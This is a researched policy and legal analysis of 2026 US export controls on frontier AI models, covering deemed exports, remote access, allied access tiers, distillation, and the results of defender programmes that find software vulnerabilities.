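The table gives the main legal terms, with examples that assume the regulations cover a model's weights.

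| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Sending or taking an item out of the United States in any manner | Copying the weights to a server in Canada |
| Reexport | Sending the item from one foreign country to another | Copying them from Canada to France |
| In-country transfer | Passing the item on within one foreign country | A Canadian company gives its copy to another |
| Release | Revealing technology or source code to someone | Letting a researcher inspect the weights |
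| Foreign person | Broadly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and any organisation not incorporated in the United States | A Canadian engineer on a US work visa |
| Deemed export | A release to a foreign person inside the United States, which counts as an export to that person's latest country of citizenship or permanent residency | Letting that engineer work with the weights in San Francisco |

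The rule on deemed exports covers source code, which programmers write and can read, but excludes object code, the form that a computer runs, according to the Harvard Law Review. An American company can therefore let a Canadian working in its New York office run a program without exporting it.

Reports conflicted on whether the June letter covered permanent residents. Anthropic said the order applied to any "foreign national", and Cyber Security News wrote that it covered "non-citizen" employees. Both terms include a Canadian with a green card. But Lutnick used the term "foreign person", which excludes permanent residents. The letter therefore covered engineers on work visas but not those with green cards.

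### The control on model weights

The Commerce Department had already tried to control AI models through a public rule. In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, its Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule), which added the weights of certain advanced closed models to the list of controlled items.

The new entry, 4E091, covered weights trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. That many operations would take about four months on 10,000 chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second. Sending these weights to any country required a licence, and BIS would presume that it should refuse, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025).

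The rule applied to copies of the weights. Someone who sends prompts to a model never receives the weights, so the rule did not require a licence for ordinary use over the internet.

Companies never had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. It set a compliance date of 15 May 2025, but that month the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told enforcement staff to ignore it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. BIS did not formally remove the text from the regulations until 19 November 2026, so they still contained an unenforced control on weights when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. He did not use it. The Trump administration had said the rule stifled American innovation, and a control on weights would have been little help because it would not have reached Fable's customers.

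### The emerging-technology ground

Lutnick relied first on Section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 act, which lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A model that finds serious software flaws by itself is new, and security agencies have good reason to care about it, but the section applies only if the model is also "technology" in the legal sense.

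According to Mayer Brown, the department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. If technology means information needed to make or use some other item, the department should be able to name that item, but the letter did not name one. The regulations' definition of technology includes the word "models", but that word was already there in 1996, long before models like Fable existed.

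The department may also have skipped a required procedure. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), the four House members who questioned the controls in June also asked whether officials had followed the act's process for identifying an emerging technology, which they said involves other departments and public notice. Kessler testified in July that is-informed letters need no interagency review, but the members had asked about a separate process. The government could argue that Congress allowed interim controls so that officials could act before a slow process was complete.

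### The military-intelligence ground

Lutnick also relied on Section 744.22(b) of the regulations. It lets BIS tell a company it needs a licence for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

Mayer Brown thought the public record gave some support to this finding of risk, because of the models' reported offensive abilities. But the firm objected to the order's scope, because it used a provision about listed countries to require a licence for every country and every foreign person, which had no precedent.

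BIS has usually written such letters much more narrowly. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department regularly sends them to American sellers of chips and chip-making equipment, requiring licences for dealings with specific Chinese customers. The letters are often a first step towards public restrictions on those customers.

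The risk of diversion, where an item sold to one buyer ends up with another, is a reasonable argument for including some friendly countries in the controls. A Chinese agency could use an account opened in Canada, for example. Anthropic also couldn't check its users' nationality quickly. But the argument is weaker for a known Canadian hospital, and weaker still for an engineer in Anthropic's own office, unless officials feared that employees would steal the weights.

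Both provisions apply only to exports and similar transfers. If using a model over the internet is not one of these, neither provision gives the department power over Fable's ordinary customers, however dangerous the model is.

### What BIS said before 2026

In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) also reports that BIS does not consider it an export when a company lets foreigners use a program hosted on an American server, provided that they can't download the program and don't receive any code, licence key or controlled technology.

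Businesses relied widely on three such opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, and all three were still on the BIS website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown. Much of the cloud industry works this way. For example, an American company can let an accountant in Paris use its tax software without treating each login as an export to France.

BIS took a similar view of "release" in a 2016 rule. Harvard Law Review quotes the agency's explanation that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release because it doesn't reveal the underlying technology. A Fable user sees even less, because the service returns only an answer and none of the model's weights, architecture or source code.

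An advisory opinion is weaker than a law, and BIS can change its advice. But American courts generally expect an agency to acknowledge and explain such a change, especially when companies have built their businesses on the earlier advice. A private letter to one company gives the rest of the industry no notice that the advice has changed.

### A prompt from Toronto

Suppose a Canadian engineer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to find a mistake in a billing program. The prompt travels to a server in Virginia, which runs the model and sends back a corrected program, while the model's weights stay in Virginia.

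Under the old opinions, Anthropic has not exported Fable, because the engineer hasn't downloaded the model or received any of its code. The corrected program does cross the border, but it is ordinary business code that needs no licence. If the answer contained controlled technology, such as information needed to build certain attack tools, Anthropic might have exported that information. Whether it needed a licence would depend on what the answer contained.

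Under Lutnick's letter, Anthropic needs a licence before the engineer sends the first prompt, whatever the prompt is about. According to text quoted by News Times, the letter required a licence for transfers "to any destination worldwide" as well as to any foreign person. If remote use is an export, that seems to cover even an American citizen working in Toronto.

| User | Under the old opinions | Under the June letter |
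|---|---|---|
| Canadian in Toronto, sending prompts | No export of the model | Export to Canada; licence needed |
| US citizen in Toronto, sending prompts | No export of the model | Probably an export to Canada; licence needed |
| Canadian on a work visa in Virginia, sending prompts | No release, so no deemed export | Deemed export to Canada; licence needed |
| Canadian with a green card in Virginia, sending prompts | No deemed export | No licence needed |
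| Canadian in Toronto who receives a copy of the weights | Export | Export; licence needed |

The engineer might not even know which model they are using. Many companies build models into their own products, so a sales system or an automated agent may pass a request to Fable in the background. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to look for these connections. It warned that a company could face a deemed-export problem if its foreign employees or contractors used a controlled model indirectly.

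Lutnick kept the same legal theory when he eased the controls. His letter of 26 June, quoted by Axios, removed the need for a licence to "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" Mythos 5 to listed organisations and their foreign employees. Under this wording, their access still counts as an export. When he lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, he cited a new evaluation of the risk and did not reject the theory.

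### The government's best arguments

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein thought the order was at least plausible. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he considered separately whether the government could control a model's weights, its dangerous answers, or all access to it.

The case for controlling weights is the strongest because they are the technology itself. Requiring a licence for foreign employees who handle the weights would fit the existing rules on deemed exports. But the requirement would not apply to customers, and it might exclude some of the researchers who could fix the safeguards.

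Export controls would reach customers if they applied to a model's dangerous answers. If Fable sends someone in another country the information needed to build a controlled cyberattack tool, that answer might count as technology under the export rules. This approach avoids the difficulty of showing a release, since the user plainly receives the answer. It also matches what officials feared. But the letter named the two models and did not mention particular answers or the controlled items they might help to build. Harvard Law Review adds that a user has at most potential access to answers the model hasn't yet written, and BIS has said that potential access is not release.

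To justify a ban on all access, the government would have to show that no narrower restriction would work. If Anthropic's filters can't reliably stop dangerous answers, officials can argue that cutting off foreign users altogether is the only safe option. The legal case therefore depends partly on the disputed facts about Amazon's jailbreak. If weaker public models could do the same work, as Anthropic reported, it is hard to see why every foreign user of Fable needed a licence.

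The government could also argue that access is equivalent to having a copy, because a user can distill the model by training another model on its answers. This argument is stronger against someone who sends millions of prompts than against the engineer in Toronto. The existing rules on object code also weaken it, because they don't treat giving someone object code inside the United States as a deemed export, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

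Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the case for suspending access before settling the technical questions. Export controls have long covered software and intangible technology, so suspension was the cautious choice if officials thought a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous abilities. That is a good reason to act quickly, but the department still needs a legal power that covers the transaction.

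Other legal powers might fit remote services better. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, under a 1977 law on economic emergencies. But that law exempts "informational materials," which might include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter. Mayer Brown suggested that the Commerce Department could also publish technical limits for models in a temporary category it keeps for newly controlled items. Developers would then know in advance which models the department meant to control, but it would still have to establish that remote use is an export.

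### The bill in Congress and the Legion lawsuit

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to items covered by its regulations. The bill was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that BIS lacked this power, since lawmakers would otherwise have had no need to grant it.

The bill is only modest evidence that existing law doesn't cover remote use. Legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency may already have, and one chamber's vote in 2026 can't settle what Congress meant in 2018. But the bill is consistent with the agency's own opinions, in which it had said for years that remote use was outside the rules. Even if the bill became law, the department would still have to show that a model is an item the regulations cover.

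*Legion LegalTech v. United States* could have produced a ruling. Legion, the American start-up whose Canadian developers lost access to Fable 5, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that the order exceeded the 2018 export act, the 1977 emergency-powers law and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions. Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction to block enforcement in the meantime.

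Legion's strongest argument was that remote access is not a release under the export rules. Its argument about informational materials was harder to win, because the protection for them is in the 1977 law and Lutnick had relied on the 2018 one. The 2018 act also exempts decisions made under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, so Legion would probably have had to persuade the court that Lutnick had acted outside his powers.

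Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored Fable, so the court never decided any of this. Anthropic, which had more at stake, negotiated with the department instead of suing over the letter.

Harvard Law Review raises another possible defence, which is that the regulations exempt software its owner has widely disseminated. Anthropic never let the public download Fable, so the exemption fits an open-weight model such as Gemma 4 much better. But if every use of Fable is a release of the model, as the department's theory implies, Anthropic had already released it to hundreds of millions of people. The department would then have to explain why that was not wide dissemination.

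### The November 2026 rule

The rule that removed the control on weights also addressed remote access, but only to chips. Chinese companies can't freely buy the best American chips, so some rent time on them at data centres in other countries. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries.

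According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the control applies when the exporter knows that a data centre, or a group of linked ones, will provide those companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. The limit equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that already supply such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

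BIS can do this without calling remote use an export, because someone still has to ship the chips. The law firm Wiley concluded that the rule narrows the agency's old position without fully overturning it. The rule depends on where a company has its headquarters, so the Toronto engineer's Canadian employer is unaffected. It also doesn't restrict a Chinese company's use of a model that runs on chips in Virginia, because nobody has exported those chips.

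With entry 4E091 gone, BIS has no control in force that was written for model weights, and it has published no rule on access to models. If officials want to stop another model quickly, they may well send another letter based on the same disputed theory. At the July hearing, a Republican congressman asked Kessler whether Congress should look harder at the agency's policies instead of funding more enforcement. S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler replied he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

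### Lessons from encryption

The US government had a similar dispute with software companies in the 1990s over encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the government regulated most strong encryption as a munition. Companies could usually export software with 40-bit keys but not with much longer ones, so Netscape offered a browser with 128-bit keys in the US and a 40-bit version abroad.

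Netscape's two browsers resemble a restricted and a public version of a model. The weaker browser was a poor product because its encryption used 40-bit keys, which have only about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 the French computer scientist Damien Doligez found one such key in eight days by trying possible values on borrowed computers.

The controls were also hard to enforce. Phil Zimmermann's free encryption program PGP spread around the world after its release in 1991. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and brought no charges. MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, which people could legally take abroad and scan.

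R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical choke points, such as shipments that inspectors can trace. That argument fits PGP, which spread despite export controls, but hosted models have a choke point in the data centre. Anthropic cut off access worldwide within hours, which Zimmermann could not have done with PGP. Open-weight models are a closer parallel to PGP because nobody can recall them once they are released.

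The encryption rules also led to an important free-speech case. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued the government in 1995. A federal judge held that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999. The appeals court withdrew that decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before those judges ruled.

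Anthropic would have more trouble making Bernstein's argument, because it keeps Fable's weights secret. Its users might have a better claim, since they mostly receive text. No court has tested that claim against an export control on a model.

Encryption exporters in the 1990s could check published rules to see which products needed a licence, whereas Anthropic learned of its restrictions from a private letter that took effect immediately. The encryption controls also lasted long enough for judges to examine them, but Lutnick withdrew the June controls a week after Legion sued.

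## Which foreign users and governments get access?

Foreign customers can generally use the public versions of American frontier models in countries where the developer sells them. Restricted versions have been much harder to get. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to organisations in more than 15 countries in June 2026, but for most of the next four months it offered the newer Mythos 5 and 5.1 only to US organisations. It now accepts applications for Mythos 5.2 and has published no nationality rule, although US officials help vet applicants for the top tier. Allied countries worry about depending on American permission, but officials in Washington fear that wider access will help Chinese competitors catch up.

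### Where nationality and location come in

A developer first decides which countries to sell in. In September, tbreak (2026) reported that Anthropic's published list of supported countries includes the United Arab Emirates for both the Claude app and the API. A company in Dubai could therefore buy Fable 5.1 when it came out, but tbreak could not confirm that anyone in the Emirates had access to Mythos 5.1. OpenAI has its own list, and in 2025 neither list included mainland China.

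A list of supported countries is easy to evade, because a Chinese company can open a subsidiary in Singapore. In September 2025 Anthropic therefore stopped selling to companies that are more than half owned by firms based in unsupported countries, wherever the buyer operates.

Anthropic checks the identity of applicants to its restricted tiers, but its published rules for the Cyber Verification Program have no citizenship requirement. The company evidently expects foreigners to apply, since individuals can use a provincial or national identity card, which the United States doesn't have, and testing firms can show a CHECK accreditation, which comes from a British government scheme. Government red teams can also apply, and the rules don't limit this to American ones. But applicants still have to get Claude from Anthropic, a cloud provider or another platform, so limits on where those companies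 sell it can keep people out.

Server location can also matter. On 30 November, Anthropic made Mythos 5.2 available to verified American public-sector security teams in AWS GovCloud (US), a part of Amazon's cloud that US citizens operate. According to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026), GovCloud is the first cloud region where approved customers can use Mythos for work that falls under the US arms-export rules. For example, an agency that writes software for a missile system can't put the code on a server where foreign staff might be able to read it.

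### From fifteen countries to one, and back

Anthropic announced on 2 June that it was extending Project Glasswing to roughly 150 new organisations, after several weeks of talks with existing partners, the security industry and the US government. It did not name the organisations or their countries. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* repeats a list of countries that the Financial Times got from an unnamed source: Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK, France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, India, Japan and South Korea.

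Most of these countries are military allies of the United States, though Switzerland and India are not. The list may be incomplete, but it includes no country in Africa, Latin America or the Gulf. Anthropic chose the organisations based on how much damage an attack on their code could do, and large software suppliers are concentrated in rich countries. That could explain much of the pattern even if Anthropic applied no political test. The company said it intended to expand "much further" geographically.

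Ten days later the export controls stopped foreigners from using Mythos 5. They did not cover the older Mythos Preview, and some early Glasswing members kept their access to it, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. A foreign partner could therefore have kept scanning its code with Preview during the suspension, while an American bank that had only Mythos 5 had to stop.

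After Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, Anthropic still offered Mythos 5, and then Mythos 5.1, only to US organisations. This limit lasted about three months longer than the legal order, through cooperation between the company and officials.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Direct access for organisations outside the US |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | Selected organisations in more than 15 countries |
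| 12 June | Mythos 5 | None |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 | None, though listed US organisations could let foreign staff use it |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 | None |
| 6 October | Mythos 5.1 | By application, with no published country rule |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 | By application, with no published country rule |

Some foreign companies probably had indirect access sooner through Claude Security, Anthropic's scanner. Anthropic announced no restrictions by country when it switched the scanner to Mythos 5 in August, so a German manufacturer could apparently get a list of flaws from a model it was not allowed to use directly.

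### What the rules allow now

*Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a post on a Korean programmers' forum, told readers that they could now apply for a model previously open only to certain US organisations. Applicants can request the current version the same way. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply, and does not mention location.

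Applicants who are allowed to apply may still be rejected. Two of Anthropic's grounds for rejection, an applicant's legal environment and the risk of forced handover, don't mention nationality but put a company at a disadvantage if its government can compel it to cooperate with the intelligence services. Anthropic's caution about organisations that mainly serve military or police customers could also exclude many of the agencies that allied governments would most like to equip.

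A Danish electricity company, for example, can buy Fable like any other customer and apply for Defense Access to sort through vulnerabilities in its own systems, with a decision due in two days. If its red team wants to attack the systems that control the grid, it needs Specialized Access, and Anthropic reviews all such applications with the US government. The company has to explain which tests it can't do in the lower tier, and Anthropic's rules don't specify how much of that explanation US officials will see.

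Foreign members of Glasswing are in the same position. According to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report, they move into the Specialized tier, where Anthropic and the government vet each member together. Washington now has a recognised role in their access, which before October depended on an invitation from Anthropic.

Foreign access to OpenAI's restricted models is less clear. The published criteria for Trusted Access do not include a nationality test, but a judgement about risk can easily take nationality into account. The limits that kept partners abroad out of the GPT-5.6 preview in June came from the government, not from OpenAI's rules.

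### What allied governments got

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, distinguishes three groups that want access: governments that want to assess a model, independent evaluators that test its safety, and defenders who want to secure their own systems. The distinction is useful because a country can get good access for one group and poor access for another.

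Britain did best at getting access to assess models. The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview in the spring and Mythos 5 in July. It tested Mythos 5 with the cyber classifiers turned off, while Anthropic was offering the model only to US organisations. This research access lets the institute warn ministers about what attackers may soon be able to do. To patch vulnerable software, such as a hospital's, Britain relies on the organisations that Anthropic admitted in June and those that have applied since October.

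The European Union can demand access to models by law, but according to RUSI, developers are reluctant to give it to the EU's AI Office because the office is a regulator. Britain's institute has no power to punish anyone, which may be one reason companies gave it early access. European defenders have had more success getting access than European officials, since seven of the countries on the Financial Times list belong to the EU.

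Japan, India and South Korea are also on that list, but Anthropic named no foreign bank, ministry or security agency, so outsiders can't check whether a Japanese bank or an Indian government agency got the model. The only South Korean case with public details is the telecommunications company that Anthropic cut off after American officials suspected it of ties to China.

Governments also sought access through top-level meetings. Leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, met in Evian, France, during the June suspension, and President Emmanuel Macron met separately with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. RUSI reports that European leaders' meetings with Trump and the AI companies did not deal with the export order and produced nothing conclusive.

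When the White House finished its framework for pre-release review in August, it was unclear whether a foreign government could count as a "trusted partner" with early access to new models. Axios asked the EU, which declined to comment, and the UK, which did not respond.

### The allied argument

The case against depending on American permission starts with June, when users in allied countries lost access to Fable 5 within hours because of a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. RUSI concludes that the US can cut allied users off from a frontier model overnight. If a hospital network or power company has built its defences around such a model, its security depends on Anthropic's relations with whichever US administration is in office.

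The argument also concerns timing. During the 30-day review under Executive Order 14409, American agencies can use a new model to find flaws in software that Europeans also run. The order appeared on the same day as the Glasswing extension, so European organisations learned both that they were getting Mythos Preview and that the US government might get its successors before them.

RUSI objects more to the lack of published criteria, and of any recourse for those denied access, than to the tiers themselves. An American company that loses access can at least lobby Congress or sue, as Legion LegalTech did, but a Belgian water company has little chance of doing either.

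One good reply is that allied countries have accepted dependence on American cloud services, chips and operating systems for decades, so the risk of losing one AI model adds little. Another is that the suspension of Fable lasted less than three weeks, and older Claude models kept working throughout. A water company with weak passwords also needs to fix those more urgently than it needs Mythos. RUSI itself warns that attention to frontier models can distract from basic measures such as proper login controls, phishing protection and checks on purchased software.

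These replies are stronger for 2026 than for later years. If defenders come to need the best models to keep up with attackers, a three-week gap could be long enough for a serious attack, and a three-month gap, like the one for Mythos 5 and 5.1, would be worse.

### The American argument

American officials and companies want to keep the lead in AI, and each additional user gives rivals another way to get at a model. Anthropic wrote in April that "the US and its allies must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology", but by September its restricted model was available only to Americans. In comments published by Anthropic, Brad Medairy of Booz Allen, a contractor that does much of its business with the US government, calls the ability to find vulnerabilities "a clear U.S. advantage" that is important to maintain.

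The simplest route for a rival is to use the model. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that automated most of an operation against about thirty targets in late 2025. The group used its own scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and splits a job into steps) with Claude, a commercially available model that Anthropic did not sell in China. The case shows that the danger is real, but it doesn't support keeping allies out of the restricted tier, because the attackers needed only an ordinary account.

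Admitting allies creates some extra risk. A foreign partner may have owners or suppliers with ties to China, which was the worry about the South Korean company, and each approved organisation has logins that someone could steal. Both problems also exist among American organisations. Vetting and security controls address them more directly than a rule about nationality, although US officials probably find it easier to investigate an American company than a foreign one.

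### Distillation

The other route is distillation. A developer writes many prompts, sends them to a stronger model (the teacher) and saves the replies, often spreading the work over multiple accounts so that none stands out. It then throws out bad replies, for example by running any code to see whether it works. Finally, it trains its own model (the student) to give a higher probability to each token of the teacher's reply, given the prompt and the tokens before it.

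Training a student model on a teacher model's replies is cheap compared with discovering good answers through reinforcement learning. If a company collects a million replies of 2,000 tokens each, the 2 billion tokens would cost $80,000 at Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million. But the student doesn't become a copy of the teacher. It needs to be a fairly good model already, and it learns mostly what the replies cover. The replies also omit the teacher's hidden reasoning, which Anthropic's classifiers protect because it would help train a student.

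On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common in the industry and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build a competitor. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in July talks.

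They have a point that the technique is standard, since developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones. But the American complaint is about distilling someone else's model and breaking the terms of service, which developers don't do when they distil their own.

People also disagree about how much of Chinese models' progress distillation explains. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in their answer, because if distillation is the main cause, American controls look more useful and Chinese engineers less impressive. Distillation could plausibly help a company follow closely behind a leader, but it is a poor explanation for anything a model does better than the models it learned from.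 Outsiders can't say much more without knowing how many replies from American models were used to train a given Chinese model.

Limiting Mythos to Americans does little to prevent distillation. Fable is the same underlying model, and anyone in a supported country can buy it. A distiller can collect Fable's replies on programming, mathematics and most other subjects. The limit protects only the replies that Fable's classifiers block, mainly on exploits and advanced biology. That matters a lot to officials worried about cyberattacks, but it covers much less than the entire American lead.

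### Domestic models, open weights and promises

Some governments and companies have responded by trying to build their own models. In Britain, a group that includes the defence contractors BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced it would design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". The European Commission presented a Technological Sovereignty Package, with a strategy for open-source software and a proposed law to expand Europe's computing infrastructure. RUSI doubts that such plans will bring real independence. A British model would probably still run on Nvidia's chips, whose export the US government controls.

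A cheaper response is to build on open-weight models, which nobody can switch off from abroad. RUSI lists regional projects such as Latam-GPT, which Chile's president announced in February, SEA-LION in Southeast Asia, Sarvam in South Asia and Falcon in the Gulf. These are mostly meant to serve local languages and needs, and they can't replace Mythos for finding software flaws. In mid-2026 some open models were close to the frontier on cyber benchmarks, but closed models were still better at developing difficult exploits.

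Open-weight models are often Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, Singapore's national programme builds on it, and Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America. American restrictions may therefore push users towards the companies that the US government wants to hold back. A country that has downloaded Qwen depends on China less than a Fable customer depends on the United States, because it keeps the version it has and relies on Alibaba only for the next one. But it has to check the model for hidden faults and find the chips to run it.

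Other customers seek commitments from their providers. After the tariff dispute of 2025, Microsoft pledged to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. This gives a European bank some assurance, but a lawsuit can take months, and the service might be unavailable in the meantime. Anthropic negotiated over the June letter instead of suing, and its foreign customers were not included in the talks.

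### Do Chinese developers hold back their own best models?

Some Chinese developers also restrict access to their most capable models, but apparently for commercial reasons. In 2025 Alibaba offered its largest model, Qwen3-Max, only through an API while publishing the weights of smaller ones. DeepSeek and Moonshot published the weights of their leading models that year, so anyone, including Americans, could download them. No Chinese developer is publicly known to run anything like the Mythos tier, in which a company gives vetted defenders a stronger version than it sells to everyone else.

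In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months, and warned that these companies could release them without safeguards. If a Chinese developer publishes the weights of such a model, a foreign electricity company that Anthropic or the US government has denied access will be able to download it, and so will hackers targeting that company's network.

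## Do access tiers reduce the danger?

Between April and November 2026, access tiers mostly restricted the hacking capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos models to approved defenders. In November, the Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Claude Mythos 5 in British tests of simulated attacks. During those seven months, defenders found flaws much faster than they could fix them. Mozilla repaired hundreds in Firefox, but open-source maintainers fixed only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. Nobody has shown how many attacks the head start prevented.

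### The head-start argument

The case for holding a model back is that defenders can use it to repair software before attackers have an equally good tool. Anthropic wrote in August that Project Glasswing had given defenders "a window of time" to do this. OpenAI justified its Daybreak programme in a similar way, warning that the window was narrowing. The benefit depends on three quantities:

flaws kept from attackers = flaws found × share fixed in time × share attackers would have used

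A flaw is fixed "in time" if defenders fix it before attackers get a comparable model, so the share fixed in time depends on how quickly rivals catch up. If defenders find 10,000 flaws and fix 10% of them in time, they fix 1,000. If attackers would have used 1% of those, the head start prevents attacks through 10 flaws. Doubling the share fixed in time would help as much as doubling the number found.

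The first quantity should leave out flaws that defenders would have found anyway with models on general sale. The formula also ignores how much flaws differ in importance. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, encryption software that runs on billions of devices, that allowed security certificates to be forged. A criminal could have used a forged certificate to run a convincing copy of a bank's website. Fixing that one flaw may have been more valuable than fixing hundreds in obscure programs.

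How early defenders find a flaw also matters. By convention, researchers give a maintainer 90 days to fix it before they publish the details. A flaw that Anthropic reported in September could still have been unpatched when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November, even if the maintainer was keeping to the 90 days.

### How many flaws did defenders find?

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found about 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mythos Preview also found 271 of the security bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* lists 180 of these as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low.

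Even one high-severity bug usually isn't enough by itself to take over a computer. Firefox runs code from websites in a sandbox, a process with few privileges, so attackers generally have to combine several bugs to escape it. Mozilla fixes such bugs without first checking whether anyone could build a working attack from them.

Claude's severity ratings were often too high. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared them with the maintainers' ratings after Anthropic updated its public ledger of flaws in open-source software in August. Of the flaws that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

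Most of the flaws seem to be real. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 by November and confirmed 94.2% of them. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this rate includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainers won't fix.

It is less clear that defenders needed Mythos to find the vulnerabilities. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), flatly denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding them. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, separates finding flaws from exploiting them. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. The best models had already nearly maxed out any good benchmark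 it had for finding flaws.

Vulnerability counts don't settle the question either. In June, 21 large software organisations published around 1,550 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities, more than three times the highest monthly total before Mythos Preview, according to Epoch AI (2026). But Anthropic's credits also paid for more searching, and the publicity led many more people to search. Epoch AI thinks better tools almost certainly explain some of the rise, and greater interest may also explain some.

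Two partners' accounts suggest that much of the gain came from better methods. Mozilla credits both stronger models and its own improved scaffolding, which sets the model narrow tasks and tests its findings. It had already found many bugs with the publicly available Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026) reports that other leading models found "a fair number of the same underlying bugs" when Cloudflare ran them in its scaffolding. These models often got no further than finding the bugs, whereas Mythos Preview could combine minor bugs into a serious attack and prove that it worked.

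Defenders can use that proof to decide which bugs to fix first. The proof would be even more useful to attackers, who need a working exploit. Restricting Mythos therefore probably denied attackers a larger benefit than it gave defenders, at least compared with the models that both could already buy.

### How many did they fix?

The best public record covers open-source software. The table combines Anthropic's May figures with those on its disclosure dashboard (2026). A mailing-list post on Openwall (2026) preserves some of the May figures.

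| Open-source findings | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws that Claude found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched rose from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. Anthropic had not yet reported most of the candidate flaws to anyone, because people have to check them first. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

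In May, Anthropic said high and critical bugs took two weeks to patch on average. This probably understates the time, because an average over completed patches leaves out bugs that were still unpatched. Mythos Preview had been out for only about six weeks, and maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high and critical bugs Anthropic had reported.

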